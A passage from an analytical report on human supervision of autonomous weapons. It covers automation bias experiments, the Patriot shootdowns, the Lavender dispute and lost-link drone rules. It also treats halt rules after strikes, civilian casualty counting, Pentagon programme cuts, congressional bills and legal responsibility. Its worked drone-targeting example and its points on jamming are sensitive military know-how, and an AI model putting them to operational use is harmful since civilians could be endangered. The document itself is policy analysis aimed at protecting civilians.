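To give people more control, commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready, but they left the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radio interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired as soon as a launcher was available. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor's seeker to find, and it found an F-18 instead.

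The officer either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Designers can guard against this mistake more easily than against misplaced trust. They can make sure that no command to prepare a weapon also releases it. In the launcher example, the supervisor should have to give a separate order to attack that names the truck.

Hawley is pessimistic about supervision in general, because people are bad at spending hours watching for something that rarely happens. Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air defence, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane also worried about the crews' "unwarranted trust in automation".

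The Army had taught the crews that trust. It drilled them in fixed procedures, gave them too little training for such a complicated system and moved them to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he has a reason to favour this explanation, but the Army's own inquiry also criticised the rote drills.

Tighter control had a drawback too. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

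### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a great deal of it in a simulated drone war. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of pictures marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

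When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. But they could check its answer only against a fading memory, and the researchers did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting.

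*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had at most ten seconds to compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and decide whether it was friendly. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random.

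In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages appear to include trials where the AI was right. For trials where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrusted it more often than they deferred to it. That conclusion is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, the 45 per cent seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

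The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study can't show this because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also not yet officers. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when it was still in training.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* gives some reason to expect less automation bias from professionals. This 2025 review counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Several of the studies that found it used online workers, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by hurrying. A drone supervisor has both expertise and a stake in the outcome, but so did the Patriot crews who trusted their system too much.

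Ignoring a machine can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The two experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that supervisors do better when they have their own evidence to compare with the machine's advice. The supervisor in the launcher example is at a disadvantage because he sees a truck only if the software has already called it a launcher. The commander could mix in pictures of ordinary trucks that the software had rejected, so that a truck on the screen would no longer be presumed to be a launcher. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray pictures.

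Such tests become more useful as the software improves. In the hills, after the second check, only about one flag in 37 would be wrong, and a supervisor could approve flags all night without seeing a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate. Ten planted pictures would add 40 minutes of work. If a supervisor approves one, the system must never pass that approval to a drone.

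### The dispute over Lavender

Press reports from the war in Gaza describe a much more hurried review. Israeli personnel reportedly approved recommendations from Lavender, a military program that helps identify suspected fighters, after about 20 seconds and treated them as equal to a human analyst's work. The journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, recounts the resulting dispute.

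The Israeli army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that the report's figures were "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. This would fit the army's looser limits on civilian deaths, and would mean officers were following a policy rather than deferring to a machine. Outsiders would need the army's own review records to settle the matter.

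An army that wants thousands of targets quickly has a strong incentive to shorten its review of each one, whatever its written procedures require. One disputed figure puts Lavender's list at 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, 50 officers working 40 hours a week would need about six weeks.

### When the link fails

Neither approval nor veto works without a radio link. ARI calls jamming the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but points out that jamming also cuts off the person who could catch the weapon's mistakes. A commander therefore has to decide before launch what a drone should do if it loses contact.

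Returning to base is predictable and saves the drone, but the drone must know where it is, and an enemy that jams radio links may jam satellite navigation too. The enemy may also follow the drone home. A drone that loiters can resume its task when the link comes back, but it uses fuel and is an easy target for enemy gunners. If it runs out of fuel over the town, it may crash there with its warhead.

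Disarming the drone protects civilians better than either of the other two options, because the drone can no longer attack even if it drifts off course. It still has to go somewhere, so the commander must combine disarming with one of those options. The commander must also decide whether a radio message can rearm the drone. If it can, the drone can resume its mission after a brief interruption, but the enemy may try to forge the message.

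A drone that loses contact with its human supervisor could keep attacking under the rules it took off with. The enemy could then end human supervision at any time by jamming the link, perhaps on market day in the hope of a massacre it could publicise. If drones instead disarm when they lose contact, the enemy can use the same jammer to protect its launchers.

The commander can set different rules in different places for drones that lose their link. In the hills, he estimates 2.4 civilian deaths if nobody intervenes. Misidentification accounts for only about 0.6 of them, so a supervisor who caught nine errors out of ten would prevent about half a death on average. The commander lets drones there continue without a link until 4.30, with one attack each. If his estimate is badly wrong, the rule allowing only four attacks before a human review still limits the damage. Outside the hills, where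 there are 1,700 civilian trucks, a drone that loses its link disarms and flies home.

When jamming blocks video, a short coded signal can often still get through, so a supervisor may be able to stop the drones even after he has lost sight of what they are doing. A commander who relies on a veto could make permission to attack expire every ten minutes unless the supervisor renews it. If the supervisor stopped renewing it, a force making 12 attacks an hour could make about two more before permission expired. The enemy could also stop the whole force from attacking with ten minutes of effective jamming, but that risk is worth accepting near a town.

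### American doctrine and a minimum review time

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 forecasts looser supervision. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates the action, but a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV quotes its forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Someone who could only watch an attack would not be supervising it, and the quoted passages don't make clear whether the person monitoring could stop an attack or how long he would have to do so.

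The forecast comes from a chapter on the future of targeting, so it does not order a change to current practice. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Directive 3000.09 would not rule out such systems, because it does not require a person to approve each attack.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that have to react at once. ARI drew the figure partly from research on drivers of automated cars. People understand very little of a new situation in under three seconds, and gain little from extra time after about seven.

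Five seconds is very short for a decision to kill. ARI itself says the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. It presents the rule as a bare minimum and says supervisors also need training and well-designed screens. In the launcher example, a supervisor could comply by spending a total of two and a half minutes on all 30 flags. A more useful rule would require testers to measure how long supervisors need to catch planted errors, and limit the number of flags each supervisor receives.

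The Cove proposes how officers should use their time in a hypothetical case where a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI. Before the commander authorises it, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and where the data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each item. A legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval.

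The legal officer's question is the most useful of these because it would expose a case based entirely on the machine's output. If the second approval took another four minutes for each of the 16 flags that pass the second check, the commander would need a second supervisor. The Cove offers the procedures as ideas for units to try and gives no results from trials.

### Meaningful human command

The Cove also reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons in September 2025. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find that idea too narrow because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them in detail. They propose instead to supervise autonomous machines through a version of mission command, which many Western armies say they practise. Under mission command, a leader explains his purpose, decides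 how much risk to accept and lets his subordinates work out how to proceed.

Hepworth and colleagues' proposal suits a commander who can't follow every drone, and it rightly stresses the orders he gives before launch. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose, and a drone following stored rules does not understand it. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. In the launcher example, command amounts to setting limits and releasing the drones, and someone still has to decide when a person must approve the attack.

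### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command could create specialists to supervise these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the armed services on career fields in robotics. People who spent years in such a career could gain the experience that Patriot crews lacked. Since the command is mainly meant to supply unmanned forces, regional commanders would probably still run the operations and be accountable for supervision.

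The memo sets a target date of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational stage. National Law Review notes that the command is still a concept and that some of its planned budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. Until the command is ready, supervisors will have to come from existing units.

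## Detecting harm, halting the force and assigning responsibility

In the launcher example, the drones in the hills may attack while jamming keeps their supervisor from seeing anything. The commander therefore requires a human review after every four attacks. The review protects drivers only if the reviewers can tell a burnt launcher from a burnt civilian truck, and armies have often failed at this even when a crew had watched the strike.

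### How armies find out whom they hit

An army can check its own sensor records for civilian harm, such as the images a drone took just before attacking and later images of the wreckage. It can also send troops to the site and question residents, hospitals and local officials. Journalists and monitoring groups such as Airwars collect photographs, names of the dead and local news reports. An army needs all of these sources because overhead cameras can't see people inside buildings, and survivors may not know whose aircraft dropped the bomb.

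Aerial video alone is unreliable for detecting civilian casualties. Lewis, the CNA researcher, reviewed 21 air strikes in Afghanistan in which ground investigators had confirmed civilian casualties. The first assessments, based on aerial video, had missed the casualties in 19 of them.

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Americans had watched a white Toyota for hours and mistaken its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for an Islamic State bomber. General Mark Milley, then America's highest-ranking officer, called it a "righteous strike". Reporters talked to Ahmadi's family and colleagues and found security camera footage of him loading containers of water. The Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days later. Kabul was full of journalists that month, and a driver killed at night on a remote hill road might get no such attention.

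### The gap in Iraq and Syria

The American-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria since 2014. Airwars puts the number at roughly 8,000 to 13,000.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017). They found that one in five of the 103 coalition air strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures implied one in 157. The sites were in three areas that Islamic State had held, so the rate may have been lower elsewhere, but that could hardly account for a thirtyfold difference.

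Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties. Investigators visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. They rejected many reports because the logs recorded no strike at that place and time, or because the video showed no civilians. But the logs contained errors, the video often lasted only seconds, and staff sometimes failed to find a neighbourhood because they spelled its name differently. Just Security argues that the American military "grades its own homework", since a commander may investigate his own decisions.

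Independent counts have faults too. Airwars depends heavily on local reports, which may blame the wrong air force or describe a dead fighter as a civilian. In Mosul, Iraqi artillery and Islamic State also killed many people. Airwars grades its evidence and publishes ranges to account for these problems. The true figure for the coalition could be well below 13,000, but the site visits make 1,400 very hard to believe.

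An army can use two incomplete lists to estimate how much both have missed. Suppose the launcher commander's staff identify six civilian trucks from video, the town council lists ten, and four appear on both lists. The council found four of the army's six, so its list may cover about two-thirds of all the trucks. The total would then be about 10 ÷ (4/6) = 15, three more than the 12 different trucks on the two lists. This estimate assumes that appearing on one list makes a truck no more likely to appear on the other. If trucks on busy roads are more likely to appear on each list, the true total is probably higher.

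### Attacks that nobody observed

Investigators can question the crew after an ordinary air strike, but an autonomous drone out of contact has no crew. If it carries its warhead into the target, the explosion also destroys its camera and memory. The strike log may contain only the drone's launch time and the fact that it didn't return, so someone who checks a family's report against the log will find no strike recorded at the place the family named. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to infer from wreckage how the Russian drones worked.

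Before launch, the commander can program each drone to send its position and one picture just before it attacks, and assign a second drone to photograph the result. Jamming may block the message, however, and the second drone gives enemy gunners another target. When neither record arrives, the commander's staff should treat the missing drone as a possible attack on a civilian truck and search its permitted area for wreckage. They should also keep a family's report of harm open until they know where every drone went.

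### A halt rule for the launcher operation

A halt rule is a condition, set in advance, that makes the force stop attacking until a human has reviewed what happened. If the commander had sent his drones over the whole area with the original software, about 51 per cent of strikes would have hit civilian trucks. If he had stopped them after three strikes, the chance that all three hit launchers would have been 0.49³, or about 12 per cent. A perfect review would then find at least one error about 88 per cent of the time.

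If the reviewers recognise only half of the errors, they notice an error in about 25.5 per cent of strikes. Their chance of noticing at least one error across three strikes falls to 1 − 0.745³, or 59 per cent. The commander would then have about a two-in-five chance of resuming an operation that mostly kills truck drivers. Better pictures of the wreckage or a longer wait for residents' reports would reduce that risk.

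His actual rule for the hills allows four attacks before a review. With the second check in place, only about one attack in 37 should hit a civilian truck, so four attacks would include at least one such error about 10 per cent of the time. The review is mainly meant to catch something much worse, such as a shared fault that makes every drone attack trucks carrying pipe.

The commander also grounds the next group immediately if there is a credible report of a civilian death, if the force attacks outside the boundary, or if his staff can't account for a drone. He stops the whole operation for a longer review once suspected civilian deaths reach four, half his limit. He acts on suspicion because proof may take weeks.

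An officer from outside the drone unit conducts the review, because the unit has a reason to overlook its own mistakes. To restart the force, the officer needs evidence that each target was a launcher, such as launch rails in the wreckage. A picture showing no bodies is not enough, since relatives may have removed them. If a target turns out to have been a civilian truck, the drones stay grounded until engineers have found the cause of the error and tested a correction.

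Stopping also has drawbacks. If reviewers wrongly suspect an error in 5 per cent of correct strikes, they will needlessly halt about 19 per cent of the groups of four. If each review must wait for daylight, three groups take three nights, and the surviving launchers can keep firing in between. The enemy can also invent civilian deaths to keep the drones on the ground. The reviewer therefore needs authority to dismiss a false report once he has evidence against it, and the commander needs piloted drones that can keep working in the meantime.

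### What a run of clean strikes proves

A few strikes that all hit launchers are too little evidence for dropping the reviews, though a commander will be tempted to do so. Drones with a true error rate of 5 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance of getting any single strike right, and their chance of a perfect record falls below 5 per cent only after 59 strikes (0.95⁵⁹). The commander would therefore need 59 strikes without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

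The drones in the hills will make about 11 strikes. Even if all 11 are correct, he can be equally confident only that the error rate is below about 24 per cent. If his reviewers recognise only half of the errors, he needs 119 apparently correct strikes instead of 59. He could add results from other operations, but only if the software, the enemy's disguises and the local traffic were much the same. Field experience can quickly expose a terrible weapon, but it takes far too long to show that a weapon is good enough to use near civilians, so most of that evidence has to come from tests before the war reaches the town.

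### Casualty tracking in Afghanistan

Counting civilian casualties can reveal patterns that no single unit would notice. ISAF set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008, partly because the Taliban often announced a death toll before the coalition knew what had happened. The cell collected reports from across the country in one database, which listed the place, cause and number of casualties for each incident. In 2011 ISAF created a larger team to study the causes and recommend changes.

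Shootings at checkpoints and near convoys were one such pattern. Soldiers who feared suicide bombers fired at cars that came too close. In early 2010 McChrystal told his troops that they had shot "an amazing number of people" and that, as far as he knew, none had proved to be a threat. As commander of the whole force, he could see a faulty procedure where a platoon that had shot at one car could see only bad luck. ISAF revised its guidance and training so that soldiers would give drivers clearer warnings before firing.

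The system depended on units to report their own mistakes, and ISAF's totals were usually lower than the United Nations'. But ISAF troops could often reach the site of an incident, while the coalition in Iraq and Syria seldom could.

### The Pentagon's 2022 plan and the cuts since 2025

In August 2022 the Pentagon issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, after what Just Security calls "damning media reporting" on strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The actions included placing staff at each major command to study civilian life and investigate harm, creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them, and building a common database of incidents. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, Voss places the plan in a worldwide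 trend that includes a NATO policy. Lawyers disagree about whether such voluntary policies could eventually become binding law.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that officials had mostly completed seven of the objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The programme therefore had serious problems before anyone tried to close it.

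In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the secretary of the army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Center. Hegseth announced no decision, but much of the work stopped. The steering committee has apparently not met since December 2024, and the Army ended funding for the database months before it was due to enter use. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline.

Commanders had asked Hegseth to keep the civilian protection programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes a survey that offered them three options: a 65 per cent staff cut, a small office in Washington or abolition. Nine chose the staff cut to save as much of the programme as they could, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase "target misidentification". The Army's civilian leadership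 thought the programme redundant, and Hegseth has long complained that lawyers and bureaucrats restrict soldiers too much.

According to ProPublica, the Pentagon's civilian protection programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some part-time. Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, give a starting figure of more than 150. Central Command had said it needed at least nine harm specialists, but it had only one left when the war with Iran began. The whole programme had cost about $80 million a year, so saving money is a weak reason for the cuts.

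This soon affected the counting of civilian casualties. In May 2026 the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped corroborate them. By late August, Fadel and Bowman's sources knew of scores of incidents that deserved at least a first review, though many were thought to be Israeli strikes. Southern Command told Airwars that it lacked the infrastructure to handle the group's casualty reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*.

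The Pentagon still counts some civilian casualties. It acknowledged in its annual report that its 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. The law still requires it to have a civilian casualty policy and run the Center, although the Center's staff has fallen from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept. The Pentagon is also developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Software can match reports to strike logs faster than people can, but it can't inspect the site of a strike, and it will repeat errors in the logs unless someone supplies other evidence.

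In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Hegseth had not approved this by the end of August. Colby partly agreed with the inspector general's findings but rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

### What Congress has proposed

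The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a central repository of failures and near misses. Senator Kelly's separate *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* explains how such a repository might work. It would require troops to report any case in which a weapon chose a target against its commander's intent, even if it never fired. Engineers could then investigate cases like that of the drone that nearly attacked a load of pipes. Kelly modelled the system on aviation safety reporting. His bill would also establish a permanent civilian harm office.

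Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act of 2026* would keep ultimate authority over each use of force with a named human commander and protect staff who report problems, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the House defence bill for reporting AI incidents. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) say the Senate proposals still leave important gaps in civilian protection.

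An earlier bill, the Protection of Civilians in Military Operations Act, would address the failures in Iraq and Syria more directly. It would move investigations outside the responsible unit's chain of command and require interviews with survivors and witnesses. Another proposal would have reopened cases from 2011 to 2023 that the military had probably dismissed by mistake, but Just Security reports that the full House never voted on it.

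The House passed its defence bill in July 2026, but the Senate has not taken up its own. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

### Acknowledgement and payments

An army that has found the people it harmed can admit what happened, apologise and pay them. American forces usually describe such payments as gestures of sympathy and accept no legal liability. In Iraq they commonly paid up to 2,500 dollars for a death.

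The best evidence that helping victims reduces backlash comes from Afghanistan. In a 2019 article, Lyall studied an American aid programme that investigated 1,061 incidents of civilian harm between 2011 and 2013. In a little over half of them, victims received help such as food, home repairs or support for a small business. Lyall argues that practical obstacles made who got help close to random. Insurgent attacks on ISAF were about 23 per cent lower on average where victims received help, but attacks on Afghan forces did not fall.

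A 2020 article by Daniel Silverman reported a similar result for American condolence payments in Iraq. The evidence of causation is weaker, because officers chose whom to pay and may have paid more readily where relations were already improving. Neither study shows that grieving families forgave the army. Help might also reduce attacks because neighbours see that the army takes responsibility, or because officers who deliver it meet informants.

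If the launcher commander paid 5,000 dollars for each of eight deaths, he would spend 40,000 dollars. That is very little compared with losing the town's help, even if payments work only occasionally. He should not treat payments as permission to kill more people, since none of this evidence suggests that money cancels the harm. He also can't pay the families of people whose deaths his staff have dismissed. Khan found fewer than a dozen payments in the files she obtained from the war against Islamic State.

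A commander who apologizes for an autonomous attack would have to explain why it won't happen again. The council might accept that a drone mistook pipes for rockets, but it would want to know whether the other drones still had the same software. The commander would have a better answer if he had already grounded them.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Suppose one of the drones in the hills kills a farmer and his son in a truck loaded with irrigation pipes. Michael Schmitt, the law professor who criticised Israel's daily limit in Gaza, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) that a person can still be responsible, because someone has to program the weapon and set its limits. A person who programs it to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and so is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and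 did nothing.

When Schmitt wrote, no fully autonomous weapon had, by his account, "left the drawing board". His argument works well when a commander tells drones to attack every truck. It is less helpful in the farmer's case, where nobody wanted the drone to attack civilians and the software made an error that its testers had not seen.

International criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended or knew. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and said that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. A mistake by an autonomous drone is even less likely to lead to prosecution than one by a human crew.

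The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanders for acts they could neither predict nor control, and pointless to punish a machine. Others call this a responsibility gap. The older doctrine of command responsibility doesn't easily fill it, because it holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and a drone can't form the intent that most crimes require.

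The responsibility gap is smaller than Sparrow suggests, because a commander can foresee a rate of error without foreseeing each victim. If the commander had released the original software over the whole area, he would have known from his staff's estimate that about half the strikes would hit civilian trucks, so he could hardly have called the drivers' deaths unforeseeable. In the hills, his staff expected an average of 0.3 civilian trucks and he had taken several precautions, so the farmer's death looks more like an accident.

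The hardest cases lie between these two, where nobody knew about the fault but a better test would have exposed it. American military law can punish negligence, for example as dereliction of duty, so a commander who ignored missing tests could face charges at home, though other officers would decide whether to bring them.

If the supervisor who approved the attack had two minutes per flag and 30 flags an hour, much of the fault would lie with whoever gave him that workload. Blaming him alone would make him what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little control. An official who approved the drone for use among civilian trucks, or waived a test, should also answer for that decision, even if he never saw the operation.

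The developer would be at fault if it hid a known defect, but victims would have great trouble suing it in the United States. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, victims' relatives sued the American government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because American law bars claims arising from combat.

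A state can be responsible under international law without proof that any individual meant to do wrong. The First Additional Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and requires compensation for violations where the case demands it. Victims may still be unable to collect. Germany's highest civil court rejected claims by relatives of people killed in the 2009 Kunduz strike because German liability law did not cover military operations abroad. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, which it had shot down in 1988, but only as part of a settlement with Iran.

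Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed making states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no one is guilty of a crime. This would spare victims' families from having to prove what a programmer should have known. A rich state might pay and carry on as before, so the proposal would not replace punishment for reckless commanders. The states that use these weapons most would also have to agree to it.

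### Records that could settle a case

Every one of these judgments depends on what people knew and did before the attack.

| Who | Possible fault | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | He released the drones although he knew, or should have known, that they would hit civilians. | The harm estimate, the test results and warnings he received, and his launch order |
| Supervisor | He approved a truck without using the time and evidence he had. | The pictures he saw, how long he took and how many flags were waiting |
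| Approving authority | He allowed a use for which nobody had tested the drone. | The legal and safety reviews, their conditions and any waivers |
| Developer | It hid a defect or supplied software that differed from the tested version. | The software version, training data and fault reports |
| State | Its forces broke the law, whichever individual was at fault. | The time and place of the attack, weapon fragments and the names of the dead |

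Much of this exists before the drones take off, so the army can preserve it even if a drone destroys its own memory. Before each launch, the commander's staff should store the exact software, target description, boundary and no-strike list outside the drone unit, where nobody involved can alter them. An engineer could then test the same software on pictures of similar trucks to see whether it mistakes pipes for rockets again. Without the drone's last picture, he might never learn exactly what it detected that night, but he could establish whether testing before the launch could have revealed the fault.

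Kelly's bill would require records good enough for a review after an attack, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". An army could claim that a cheap drone has no room for a recorder or that jamming prevented it from sending anything. Neither claim would excuse the army for losing the test results or the launch order. Secrecy may still keep the records from the families of those harmed, so an investigator from outside the chain of command should at least be able to read them and tell the families what the investigation found.
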